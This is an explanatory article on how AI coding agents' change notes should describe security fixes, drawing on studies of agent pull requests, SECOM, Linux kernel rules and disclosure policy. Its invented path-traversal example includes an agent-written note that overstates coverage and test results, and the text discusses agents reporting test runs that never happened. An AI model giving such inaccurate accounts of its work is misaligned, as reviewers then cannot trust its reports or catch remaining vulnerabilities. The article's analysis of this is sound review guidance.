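# Explaining security-relevant code changes written by AI agents

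## Security-relevant changes, review and the text that accompanies them

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. Examples are OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. The agent usually also writes the text that explains each change to a human reviewer. A poor explanation wastes some of the reviewer's time for most changes, but when the change affects a login check, an encryption setting or the handling of untrusted input, it can lead the reviewer to miss a security hole that no one else may notice.

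### From an edit to a merged change

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores every version of every file. They save each change as a commit, a set of edits with an author, a date and a short message. The diff shows line by line what the edits add and remove. On GitHub, the largest host of repositories, contributors commonly offer their commits to a project through a pull request, which combines the diff with a title and a written description. In code review, other people read the proposal, comment on it, ask for corrections, and approve or reject it. If the maintainers, who run the project, are satisfied, one of them merges the pull request, which makes the edits part of the main code. Otherwise they close it unmerged. Submitting code also triggers automatic checks. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) lists automated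 tests, vulnerability scans and a check that the change fits the rest of the project.

Several kinds of text explain a code change. A commit message accompanies a single commit and is often one line long. A pull request description introduces the whole proposal to reviewers. A work report is the agent's own account of what it did and what it established, written at the end of a task and addressed first to the person who set the task. Any of these can be called a "change note". The evidence behind a work report is the trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and the results its tools returned. Reviewers normally see the diff but not the trajectory.

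The volume of such text has grown fast. In March 2026, 17% of pull requests began as an agent's draft, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese account of GitHub's yearly platform review, *Octoverse* (2026). By September the share had passed 40%, or 110 million pull requests in one month.

Many of these changes are merged quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 18,375 agent-supported pull requests with 95,759 human-written ones in 391 Java repositories. The agent-supported changes were larger, with a median of 93 changed lines of Java against 52, yet their median time to merge was 0.6 hours against 9.7. Most of the repositories are small, with a median of three contributors, so some of the speed may come from developers merging what their own agent has just produced. The reader of a change note may also be an automated reviewer. *CodeHealth Predicts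 the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

### Changes an agent wrote and changes it helped with

An agent may have written all or only part of a change described as "AI-written". When a maintainer assigns an issue (a bug report or request) to Copilot, the agent writes the code and opens the pull request by itself, and it probably writes the change note too. When a programmer writes most of a change by hand and an agent helps with part of it, either or both may have written the note.

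It is often hard to tell from public records whether an agent or a person wrote a change. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin act through their own accounts, while a pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the account of the developer who ran the agent. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for other traces, including the "trailer", a closing line in a commit message that credits an agent as co-author. They found 850,157 commits up to late 2025 with some trace of Claude Code, of which only 28,154 came from the agent's own account. When they labelled part of their data by hand, they had to distinguish commits the agent had written from human commits that only carried the trailer.

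Their census also shows that research on pull requests can miss much of the use of coding agents. Claude Code mostly leaves its traces in commits and Codex almost entirely in pull requests, so a search of pull requests alone misses 79% of the repositories where commits reveal Claude Code. Findings about agents' pull request descriptions therefore heavily overrepresent some products and may not apply to the commit messages of others. Some use leaves no trace at all. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents ubiquitous in its sample of new projects, even though a significant amount of their activity went undetected.

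### What makes a change security-relevant

A change is security-relevant if it fixes, adds, removes or alters a protection, or changes what an attacker could reach, whether or not its author says so. The clearest case is a fix for a known vulnerability. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples written by agents. One repairs an open redirect, a flaw that lets an attacker use a trusted site's address to send visitors to another site. The other replaces an outdated library because of CVE-2023-36665, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities.

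Hardening makes attacks more difficult without fixing a specific vulnerability. Examples include stricter input checks, tighter default settings and tests for a login routine. The remaining, more awkward cases are ordinary changes that alter a protection as a side effect. Tidying up a function may remove a permission check, and a new feature may expose a server address that outsiders could not reach before. The author of such a change may not have thought about security, in which case the accompanying note doesn't mention it.

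Agents do produce such mixed changes. Siddiq and colleagues often found agents adding or extending a login mechanism as part of a larger feature, without presenting the work as a security change. Agents similarly described input checks as code quality work. This happened even though the researchers had selected these pull requests because their text contained security vocabulary.

### Three kinds of claim

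A change note mixes claims that need different evidence. For example, in another pull request from the same study, the agent set out to prevent header injection, an attack that inserts extra lines into the control information of a web message. Its change strips newline characters from the relevant values and adds unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single functions.

That the code now strips newlines is a claim about the code. A reviewer can check it against the diff.

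Suppose the agent had added that it ran the whole test suite and every test passed. A reviewer could check this claim about the work done against the trajectory, which would include the test command and its output if the agent had run the tests. The diff would not be enough, because a diff can contain tests that nobody has run. A reviewer without the trajectory could rerun the tests, but that would show only that they pass now, not that the agent ran them.

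The claim that header injection is no longer possible concerns the security effect of the change. Even a complete trajectory may not be enough to verify it, since the agent could have done everything it reported and still overlooked a second route by which an attacker's text reaches the header. Someone has to try hostile input or trace every path through the program. A note can therefore describe both the code and the agent's work accurately and still be wrong about security. It is also possible for the fix to be sound when the note reports a test run that never happened.

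### The AIDev dataset and its two security samples

Much of what researchers know about agents' change notes comes from one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by the five agents named at the start, from 116,211 GitHub repositories, with a cutoff of August 1, 2025. Most studies of review use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub bookmarks and a rough measure of popularity. For this subset, the dataset includes titles, descriptions, comments, review verdicts, commit messages and diffs. It doesn't include trajectories, so researchers can use it to test claims about the code but not most claims about the work done. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes an earlier release, which had 456,535 pull requests and a popularity threshold of 500 stars,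 so two papers that cite AIDev may use different samples.

The curated pull requests are unevenly distributed across agents and repositories. Codex accounts for 21,799 of them, close to two thirds, and Claude Code for only 459. One repository supplies 8,913, while the median repository supplies two. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that only 24.2% of the curated pull requests received a formal review, and only 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's.

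Two teams searched these same 33,596 pull requests for security work and got samples of very different sizes. Siddiq and colleagues searched titles and descriptions for words such as "vulnerability", "password", "token" and "encryption", which gave 2,598 candidates. Two of the researchers then checked the candidates by hand, keeping those whose primary intent was to prevent, mitigate, detect or remedy a security risk. They confirmed 1,293, or 3.85% of all the pull requests. On a trial batch of 335, the two agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The hand check was clearly necessary, because only 13 to 37% of matches for broad words such as "patch" and "token" were genuine, although every match for "CVE" or "malicious" was.

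*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) used 66 security terms to find candidate pull requests, and counted a generic word like "fix" only in the same sentence as one of those terms or within 100 characters of it. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, screened the titles and descriptions of the 1,047 candidates and accepted 675. The two teams' search terms explain part of the difference between their samples. Rabbi and colleagues included "crash" and "race condition", which the other team left out, but had no general terms for logins, passwords or encryption. Their human check covered only pull requests the model had accepted, so it doesn't show how many security-related ones the model wrongly rejected.

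More fundamentally, both searches rely on the text of the pull request. If an agent removes a permission check under the title "simplify request handling", neither search will find it, and the change ends up in the comparison group of non-security work. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such cases to be comparatively rare, but they did not inspect the roughly 31,000 pull requests that matched no keyword. Description length may also distort the counts, because shorter descriptions have fewer chances to match a keyword. Codex's security pull requests have a median description of 42 words, against 421 for Claude Code, and Codex also has the lowest share of security work (1.3%, against 14.6% for Claude Code). The 3.85% is best taken as the share of changes whose text identifies them as security work. Measuring how often notes leave out the security side would require reading a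 sample of diffs chosen without regard to the text.

### What security work agents do, and how it fares in review

Fewer than half of the changes described as security-related in their accompanying text fix known vulnerabilities. Siddiq and colleagues sorted their sample into four groups and counted 14 pull requests in two groups each.

| Type of security change | Pull requests | Share merged, of those closed | Median hours until closed |
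|---|---|---|---|
| New or extended security feature | 554 | 64.6% | 9.95 |
| Vulnerability fix | 506 | 53.9% | 3.35 |
| Configuration or compliance | 134 | 70.1% | 0.86 |
| Dependency update | 113 | 65.7% | 4.36 |

The agents take on different kinds of security work. About half of Copilot's security pull requests are vulnerability fixes, and 81.2% respond to an existing issue, so a person had often defined the problem first. More than two thirds of Claude Code's security pull requests are for security features. Restructured code appeared in 957 pull requests, tests in 755 and documentation in 692, compared with 434 for input validation and 377 for login or permission logic. The most common motive was improving functionality (890 cases), followed by mitigating a vulnerability (741). Reviewers of agents' security work therefore usually have to find the protective code among other changes.

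Maintainers merged 61.5% of the closed security pull requests and 77.3% of the other closed ones. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours, about seven minutes, for the rest. Rabbi and colleagues found a similar merge rate for security work in a smaller sample, with 52.4% merged and 15.1% still open, or about 62% of closed pull requests merged. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the gap between security and other pull requests as a sign that people examine agents' security changes more strictly.

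Some of that is probably right, but the headline numbers exaggerate it because the mix of agents differs between the two samples. Codex dominates the ordinary pull requests, and its ordinary changes close in about a minute and merge 85.8% of the time. Copilot and Devin, whose ordinary pull requests merge only a little over half the time, supply about two thirds of the security sample. If each agent's security changes had merged at the same rate as its other work, the overall figure would have been around 65%, not far above the 61.5% observed. Security changes merged less often than the same agent's other work by 5.9 percentage points for Copilot, 3.7 for Devin and 15 for Claude Code, though the Claude Code figure is based on only 67 pull requests. Codex and Cursor had no such shortfall.

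The evidence for a delay is stronger. Security work took longer for every agent, with a median of 23.8 hours for Devin, against 7.7 for its other work, and 18.3 for Copilot, against 12.9. The size of the change also matters. Siddiq and colleagues used description length to estimate size, and found no significant difference in merge rates between security and other pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions. Among the third with the longest descriptions, security pull requests merged less often (53.4% against 60.2%) and took a median of 16.5 hours to close, against 5.7 for the others.

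Maintainers also merge people's security changes less often than their other work. In 198 of the same repositories, the team confirmed 634 human-written security pull requests. Maintainers merged 79.2% of these, compared with 83.5% of other human work. The rate for human security pull requests is well above the agents' 61.5%, although the agents' figure covers all 520 repositories with a security pull request, not just those 198. None of these rates measures whether the changes were correct, and some of the merged changes introduced new weaknesses.

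These findings cover pull requests that agents opened between late December 2024 and the end of July 2025, and acceptance rates have changed since. According to GitHub figures reported by @IT, 83% of pull requests with agent involvement were merged within two weeks in February 2026, compared with 86% of those without. By September, the rate for pull requests with agent involvement had risen to 90%, while the rate for the others remained at about 86%. These figures do not separate security changes from other changes.

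## What a security change note should contain

A reviewer of a security-relevant change has to decide whether the problem is real, how soon to release the fix, whether the code solves the problem and whether it introduces anything unwanted. The diff alone is rarely enough, because it contains the new code but not the attack that made it necessary or the files that the author didn't touch.

In a hypothetical web application, logged-in customers can download their reports. The download endpoint (an address where the application accepts requests) adds the file name in the request to the path of the reports folder. Because `..` in a path means "one folder up", a customer who requests `../config/secrets.env` receives the application's stored passwords. This weakness is called path traversal. A coding agent finds the flaw, fixes the download endpoint using a third-party package, and opens a pull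 request. The agent does not fix a second endpoint, which exports several reports as one archive and builds its paths in the same way.

### Eight contents and the decisions they support

The note should identify the weakness and its root cause. The weakness is the general type of flaw, and an author can give its number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue in which path traversal is CWE-22. The root cause is the specific mistake, in this case that the code never checks where the combined path leads. A reviewer needs the cause to judge whether the fix is in the right place. An agent that mistook the characters `../` for the cause might delete them from the file name. An attacker could then send `....//`, which becomes `../` after the deletion.

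How urgent a fix is depends on who could exploit the weakness and under what conditions. A flaw open to anyone on the internet may justify an emergency release, while one open only to administrators can often wait for the next scheduled release. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that maintainers sometimes hesitate to deploy an update whose text doesn't identify it as security-relevant. It also cites the Equifax breach, which exposed data on 143 million US consumers through a flaw in the web framework Apache Struts, months after a patch had come out. The breach shows the harm a delayed update can cause, though the paper doesn't attribute the delay to a vague commit message.

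Listing the affected entry points and versions helps reviewers decide where to test and release managers decide which older versions need the fix. Linux kernel contributors indicate the affected versions with a line that begins "Fixes:" and identifies the commit that introduced the bug. Anyone who maintains an older version can then check whether it contains that commit. Most Linux installations run kernels whose maintainers pick individual patches from the main project, so the kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* asks authors to include anything that could help route a change to those maintainers.

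If the note explains how the change removes the weakness, the reviewer can compare that explanation with the code. In the example, the server now works out the final location of the requested file and refuses the request if that location is outside the reports folder. A reviewer can check whether the diff does this and see that the method would stop `....//`.

The author should then list what the change does not cover. Reviewers are least likely to work this out alone, because the export endpoint is not in the diff. A reviewer who knows about it can hold the pull request until the agent fixes both endpoints, or merge now and open an urgent follow-up, but one who doesn't will probably close the issue. If the agent believes that nothing else is affected, it should describe how it searched, since "no other endpoint has this flaw" could mean that it checked every endpoint or none.

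Side changes, new dependencies and new permissions may need a separate decision. A dependency is a package of other people's code that usually runs with all the application's rights and may bring in further packages. A reviewer told about the new package might reject it here, because Python and many other languages can already check whether a path lies inside a folder. The kernel's rules require contributors to solve only one problem in each patch (a change usually sent by email) and to submit bug fixes separately from other improvements.

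Evidence helps the reviewer decide what to check again. A useful test carries out the attack, fails before the fix and passes after it. A pass on the new code alone proves little, because the test might have passed on the old code too. The author should also give the commands, so that others can repeat the test, and the exact commit tested, because an agent may edit the code again after its last test run. Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* similarly requires an AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug to try to build a reproducer, which is a program or input that triggers the bug. The assistant must then confirm the fix with the reproducer or by repeating its complete analysis. Repeating the analysis is weaker evidence, because the assistant could misread the code the same way twice.

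Finally, the note should state what the AI did and what a person checked. If the agent wrote both the fix and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so the reviewer has reason to test the fix with an attack of their own. The note should also name a person who understands the change, so the reviewer has someone to question.

### Two notes for the same fix

Here is a fluent but inadequate note for the invented change.

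> **Fix path traversal flaw in file downloads**
>
> This pull request fixes a critical flaw by adding standard path validation to sanitize all user-supplied file names, so attackers can no longer reach files outside the permitted folder. The change is backward compatible and includes tests. All tests pass.

A good note for the same diff could look like this.

> **Block path traversal in /download (CWE-22); /export still open**
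>
> Any logged-in customer could read any file that the application can read, including its stored passwords. This change fixes the flaw in `/download`, but `/export` has the same flaw and is still exploitable (issue 412). The fix adds one package, `pathguard` 2.1.0. A new test fails on the old code and passes on the new. Ana Ruiz has read the diff but not the package's source.
>
> *Cause:* `download()` joined the requested name to the reports folder without checking the result.
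>
> *Affected:* releases 4.2 to 4.6, starting with commit `3f9c2ab71d04`.
>
> *Fix:* the server resolves the full path, including `..` and symbolic links, and returns "404 Not Found" unless the result is inside the reports folder.
>
> *Not covered:* a search for every call that opens or sends a file found two other endpoints. `/logo` is safe because it uses a fixed name, but `/export` is still exploitable. Customers may already have read the stored passwords, so an administrator should change them.
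>
> *Side effects:* symbolic links from the reports folder to other folders stop working. The change adds no new permissions.
>
> *Evidence:* `pytest tests/test_download.py` gives 1 failure on `a41d07be92c5` (the old code plus the new test), because the server returns a file from outside the folder. It gives 6 passes on `e7b05512fa3c`. The agent did not run the full test suite, which needs a database it could not reach.
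>
> *Who did what:* the agent found the flaw and wrote the fix, the test and this note. Ana Ruiz reran the test on `e7b05512fa3c`.

The differences matter most where the first note sounds most confident.

| Words in the first note | What is wrong | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|
| "critical" | No attacker and no conditions | How soon to release |
| "all user-supplied file names" | False, because `/export` still accepts them unchecked | Whether to close the issue |
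| "industry-standard path validation" | Hides a new outside package | Whether to accept the package |
| "fully backward compatible" | False for symbolic links that leave the folder | Whether to warn users |
| "comprehensive tests. All tests pass" | No command, no commit, no failure on the old code, and the full suite never ran | What to test again |

The most serious problem in the first note is the word "all". A reviewer who reads the diff will find correct code for the download endpoint, which makes the broader claim more believable. The note also has no information about affected releases, passwords that may already have leaked, or any person's part in the work.

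The example assumes a private repository. In a public one, the line about `/export` would point attackers to an unfixed vulnerability. What an author should withhold from the public before a release is a separate question.

### What existing conventions ask for

Three sets of advice cover much of this list. One is SECOM, a convention for security commit messages that Sofia Reis and three colleagues proposed in 2022. *SECOMlint* (Reis, Abreu and colleagues, 2023) describes the five parts of a SECOM message. The header contains the label `vuln-fix`, a short description and the vulnerability's identifier, if one exists. The body explains the vulnerability, its impact and the fix, in that order. Next comes the metadata, which includes the CWE number, the severity, a numerical severity score, the method of detection, the commit that introduced the flaw and a link to the report. The last two parts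 list the people who reported and reviewed the problem and the references to bug trackers.

Reis and colleagues derived these fields from commit messages linked to two public vulnerability databases and from feedback gathered with the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. They also drew on general guides to writing commit messages. One message that prompted the work, for the fix to CVE-2022-35928, was a brief statement that the developer had fixed a security issue with passwords. It lacked the identifier, the type of weakness and the severity. Some developers are vague on purpose, to avoid helping attackers, but this makes the fix harder for others to find or understand later. Only about 9% of the vulnerabilities in the public databases have a link to the code that fixed them.

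SECOMlint checks commit messages against the SECOM convention and calculates the share of rules each one meets. Reis and colleagues ran it on 500 ordinary security commit messages, which met 76.01% of the rules on average, and on 500 from an experiment in which a security engineer used SECOM, which met 86.61%. The tool also recognised about 20 relevant items per message in the second group, compared with 5 in the first. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because people who follow a template produce text that fits it, and a terse message meets some of the rules, such as the length limit, without any effort. Reis and colleagues did not test whether readers understood the fixes better or found more mistakes in them.

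A related study, *Are security commit messages informative? Not enough!* (2023), also led by Reis, measured how much information existing messages contain. It checked for six kinds of item: a vulnerability identifier, a CWE number, a severity, a security term such as "bypass", an action such as "fix", and a word for a flaw such as "bug". Islam's work is an independent replication that extended the period to October 2025 and added code hosts other than GitHub.

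| Level | Items required | GitHub to August 2022, original study | GitHub to October 2025, Islam | Other hosts to October 2025, Islam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | All six | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Very good | Identifier, security term, action, flaw | 2.39% | 2.11% | 0.76% |
| Good | Security term, action, flaw | 11.44% | 8.22% | 35.77% |
| Medium | Action, and either a flaw or a security term | 29.48% | 31.03% | 41.70% |
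| Poor | At least one | 41.70% | 43.07% | 19.91% |
| Very poor | None | 15.00% | 15.56% | 1.86% |

For the original period, Islam's GitHub results were within three percentage points of the original results at every level. Messages after August 2022 are worse. Subtracting the earlier messages from Islam's full GitHub set leaves 9,940, of which 63% are poor or very poor, compared with 56% of the earlier ones.

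These levels measure whether certain words are present, not whether a message is true or explains anything. "Fix bypass flaw" would count as good. So would the inadequate note above, which contains "fix", "flaw" and "sanitize", and it would outrank 86% of the messages in the original study. Both studies mainly covered messages written by people, who tend to write too little, and Islam removed messages from known bots. Language models easily produce security vocabulary, so a dictionary check is a much poorer test of an agent's note.

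A fixed format doesn't guarantee an informative message either. Conventional Commits, a popular format and one of the sources for SECOM, starts each message with a type, such as "fix:". Islam found that only 8.5% of security messages in this format were good or very good, compared with 24.3% of other security messages. Part of that gap probably comes from differences between projects, because the other group includes many messages from Linux and Ubuntu, which score well for reasons that may be unrelated to the format.

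The Linux kernel's rules for patch descriptions come from its maintainers' experience, and *Submitting patches* presents them as suggestions that improve a patch's chances of acceptance. The author should first convince the reviewer that a problem exists, then describe its effect on users, and then explain the technical solution in plain English. An author who claims an improvement in speed or memory use should back it with numbers and state the downsides. The description must also make sense without links or earlier versions of the patch, since some reviewers won't have seen them. No experiment has isolated the effect of these rules. In Islam's data, about 40% of the kernel's security messages are good or very good, compared with 8% for npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. This difference is consistent with a benefit from the rules, but longer messages have more chances to match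 the dictionary, and the kernel differs from npm packages in many other ways.

The third set of advice is about pull requests in general. For *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) collected 22 guides by companies and practitioners, stopping when the last five added nothing new. They derived eight elements of a pull request description from these guides: the purpose of the change, the reason for it, an explanation of the code, links to related issues, the type of feedback wanted, a suggested order for reading the files, an explanation of the tests, and screenshots.

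Unlike the other two conventions, this one has had a large test. Pirouzkhah and colleagues examined about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, using data from 2019, and found that most elements of a description had a negligible relationship with how the review went. They left out screenshots and, more importantly for security, the reason for the change, because the language model that labelled the descriptions could not identify it reliably. Its precision was 0.30, so most of the passages it marked as reasons were not. They measured outcomes such as merging, waiting time and the number of comments, so the study cannot show whether a description helps a reviewer catch a vulnerability. Only 13.66% of the descriptions explained the tests, while more than half had a purpose and an explanation of the code.

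Set against the eight contents of a security note, the three conventions have gaps in similar places.

| Content | SECOM | Linux kernel rules | Eight elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness and root cause | Description and CWE number | The underlying problem | Reason |
| Attacker and conditions | Impact and severity | Effect on users, circumstances that trigger the bug | None |
| Entry points and versions | Commit that introduced the flaw | "Fixes:" line | None |
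| How the fix works | Third part of the body | Technical detail in plain English | Explanation of the code |
| What it does not cover | None | For AI-found bugs, what the assistant could not build, test or reproduce | None |
| Side changes and dependencies | None | One problem per patch, dependence on other patches | None |
| Evidence | Detection method only | Reproducer, tests and tools used | Explanation of tests |
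| AI and human work | Names of reporters and reviewers | Tools, prompts, affected parts, sign-off | None |

An agent could fill in every SECOM field truthfully for the example without mentioning `/export` or the new package. Projects that use SECOM for agents' work should therefore add fields for remaining exposure, side changes and test evidence.

### Disclosing AI involvement and taking responsibility

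Reviewers want to know which parts of a change AI produced and which person is responsible for them. The Linux kernel has rules on both, and its developers changed their minds about the first in 2026.

The *AI Coding Assistants* page for kernel 7.0 had an "Assisted-by:" tag where contributors named the agent and model version. In July the developer Jeff Layton proposed removing it because not everyone used it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had made clear what the information was for. Laurent Pinchart (2026) replied on the kernel's mailing list that separate guidelines would still call for disclosure.

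Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, then proposed a milder change by Christian Brauner, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), which shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model). Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested also naming the kind of help in brackets, for example "design, codegen, tests". By September the documentation had the shorter tag, without Ryabitsev's addition.

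On October 8, 2026, the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of roughly 30 kernel developers, agreed to abandon the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried it, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. Although the first figure is a share of changes and the second a share of people, reviewers could clearly infer very little from a missing tag. The removal was still a proposal in mid-October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. The November 5 version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer includes the tag.

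Pinchart objected that a project needs clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. Torvalds has the stronger argument about the tag, because "LLM" alone doesn't help a security reviewer decide what to inspect. His argument is much less persuasive against detailed disclosure, because a reviewer who learns that the agent wrote the only test for its own fix knows what to check next.

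The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* applies when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution, including an AI-written description of human-written code. It suggests stating which tools were used, the prompts or a summary of them, which parts of the contribution were affected and how the contributor tested the result. Maintainers may test the contribution more, give it lower priority or reject it, and contributors should expect more scrutiny the more of the work a tool generated. The Summit suggested putting this information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but git does not store the letter with the individual commits, so people who investigate the code years later may not see it.

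Language models may also change a note after its author has finished it. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a plan to use Meta's language models to review kernel patches and to write and edit commit messages. Several models process each patch to try to filter out invented statements. If a model changes a security claim, the person who accepts the patch needs to read the new wording, because the original author never vouched for it.

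An AI agent still must not add a "Signed-off-by" line. Adding this line certifies the Developer's Certificate of Origin, which under the kernel's rules only humans can legally do. The contributor declares one of three things: that they wrote at least part of the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on earlier work under a suitable licence, or that they are passing on, unmodified, a change from someone who made the same declaration. They also accept that the project will keep a permanent public record of it. The declaration is useful because someone can be held accountable if it proves false, and a piece of software can't be.

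A sign-off certifies only the origin of the work and the right to submit it, so it does not show that the code is secure or how long the person spent on the change. *AI Coding Assistants* separately requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, make sure that it meets the licensing requirements and take full responsibility for the contribution. Contributors should not submit work they cannot fully defend, and maintainers may reject such work without a detailed review.

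Kernel developers have other tags for specific checks. "Tested-by" records that the named person tested the patch successfully in some environment. "Reviewed-by" records that someone did a technical review and knows of no problem that should keep the patch out. A security note needs the same precision, with or without the tags. In the example, Ana Ruiz reran one test and read the diff. "Reviewed by a human" would be true, but readers might assume she had also examined `pathguard`.

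### Keeping the note short enough to read

One objection to such notes is their length. The good note in the example is several times as long as the bad one, and a reviewer with twenty pull requests waiting may not read either. SECOMlint warns when the body of a message exceeds 75 words, and the kernel guidelines advise treating a growing description as a sign that the patch needs splitting. Splitting works well when a change does several things, but the example fixes a single flaw, and its note is long because the circumstances are complicated.

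A better answer is to rank the contents. A fact belongs near the top if it could change the reviewer's decision and the reviewer is unlikely to notice it in the diff. For most security fixes this gives roughly the following order:

1. What remains exposed after the change
2. The weakness, and who could exploit it
3. New packages, new permissions and changes in behaviour
4. The strongest evidence, or the lack of any, and what a person checked
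5. Affected versions
6. The root cause
7. How the fix works
8. Commands, outputs, commit identifiers and the details of the AI's part

The first four belong in a short summary. In the example they take up fewer than 75 words, and the title includes the most important fact, that `/export` is still open. The weakness comes first in the summary only because the rest makes no sense without it. The root cause and the explanation of the fix rank low because a reviewer who reads the code will find them anyway. They become more valuable when someone has to change that code again.

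Everything else can go under labels below the summary, so a reader can find one item without reading the others. On GitHub, the author can put it in a collapsible block. The author can link to long test logs but should state the result in the text, following the kernel's rule that a description should make sense without outside resources. The order depends on the reader. A release manager who maintains old versions will want the affected versions first, and a maintainer of a public library may need them in the summary.

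This ranking is based on reasoning, and no experiment has compared it with others. The survey by Pirouzkhah and colleagues, with 57 valid responses, only partly supports it. Developers valued the purpose, the reason and links to issues in most pull requests, but they valued explanations of tests less consistently. However, the survey was about changes in general, and a missing test matters more when the change is supposed to stop an attacker.

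A small change, such as replacing a library version with a patched one, may need only two or three sentences, and the author can leave out permissions if there are none to report. The note should always cover remaining exposure and evidence, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the agent found nothing or never looked. The kernel's instructions require AI assistants to state explicitly when they could not build or test a fix, or could not reproduce the bug, because maintainers were losing too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

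## How much to say publicly before a fix has reached users

A full note on a security fix helps reviewers and release managers, but in a public repository attackers can read it too, while nearly every installation still has the flaw. Installations can stay vulnerable for weeks. In mid-October 2026, Linux developers published a four-line fix for a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that lets an attacker take over some servers without logging in. On October 31, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their versions of Linux as vulnerable. One researcher had already seen scanning that looked like a search for this bug, though nobody had reported mass exploitation.

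### The case for quiet fixes

Linux kernel developers have long fixed security bugs in public without drawing attention to them. *CVEs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains part of their reasoning. Almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but often nobody can tell when the bug is fixed. Labelling only the recognised cases could suggest that the other fixes can wait, so the developers advise users to install all released changes. A team does assign a CVE number to any fix it identifies as a potential security issue, but by default only after the fix is in a stable kernel.

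According to *Security bugs* in the Linux kernel documentation, Linux kernel developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready. A reporter or an affected company can ask for an embargo (an agreed period of secrecy) of up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but only to allow for testing and large rollouts. The original report, any exploit and the reporter's name stay confidential even after the fix is released, unless the reporter agrees to publication.

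The blogger jefftk, in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), describes the assumption behind this practice, which is that among so many changes, attackers often won't notice the important one before people have patched their machines. *PatchSeeker* (2025), which matches vulnerability records to the commits that fixed them, cites studies in which one in four open-source projects went further and fixed security bugs without ever announcing it. The kernel developers' argument doesn't justify that, because people who choose which updates to install never learn that the fix was urgent.

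### The case for explicit disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, the maintainers prepare a fix, and the details come out on an agreed date, traditionally within about 90 days. Users get the explanation and the fix together. This approach depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime, and several projects have shortened their deadlines for that reason.

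CPANSec, which handles security for Perl's public collection of modules, cut its default embargo from 28 days to 14 in April 2026 because language models and cheap computing had made vulnerabilities faster to find. Maintainers can still ask for more time. The desktop software project GNOME (2026) moved to a 30-day deadline for issues reported from August 1, partly because outside contributors sometimes fix a flaw once it has a CVE number, and 90 days of secrecy mainly kept them from starting.

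The kernel developers went further for flaws found with AI. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds proposed treating all of them as public, in a message quoted by Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer. Tarreau's patch to *Documentation* (2026) then added the rule, on the grounds that several researchers tend to find the same bug with AI, often on the same day. Reporters are still not allowed to publish a reproducer. GNOME's announcement called this policy extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel pressured to fix everything urgently.

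Simultaneous discovery is a good reason to keep embargoes short but a weaker reason to have none, since a second researcher who finds a bug isn't necessarily an attacker with a working exploit. The kernel developers also argue that a small closed group can do less testing of any private fix and is more likely to miss a legitimate use that the fix breaks.

### Recognising a fix from the diff

The Linux flaw Dirty Frag shows how a quiet fix can fail. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two related vulnerabilities on April 29 and 30, 2026, and sent patches to the public Linux networking mailing list. On May 7, Kim gave the details to a private list for Linux distributors. An unrelated person published an exploit for one of the flaws the same day.

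Kim had planned to disclose on May 12 but published everything after the embargo broke, including an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control on all major distributions. LWN reported that users had no patches to install at the time. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) took responsibility for one of the public exploits and said it came from the public fix, not from a leak.

Afterwards, jefftk gave the fix to three AI models. All three identified it as a security patch from the whole commit. From the diff alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated this as certain, ChatGPT 5.5 as probable and Claude Opus 4.7 as improbable. The test used one run per model, no ordinary commits for comparison, and a question that already mentioned security. Still, it suggests that even a discreet commit message helped readers recognise the fix.

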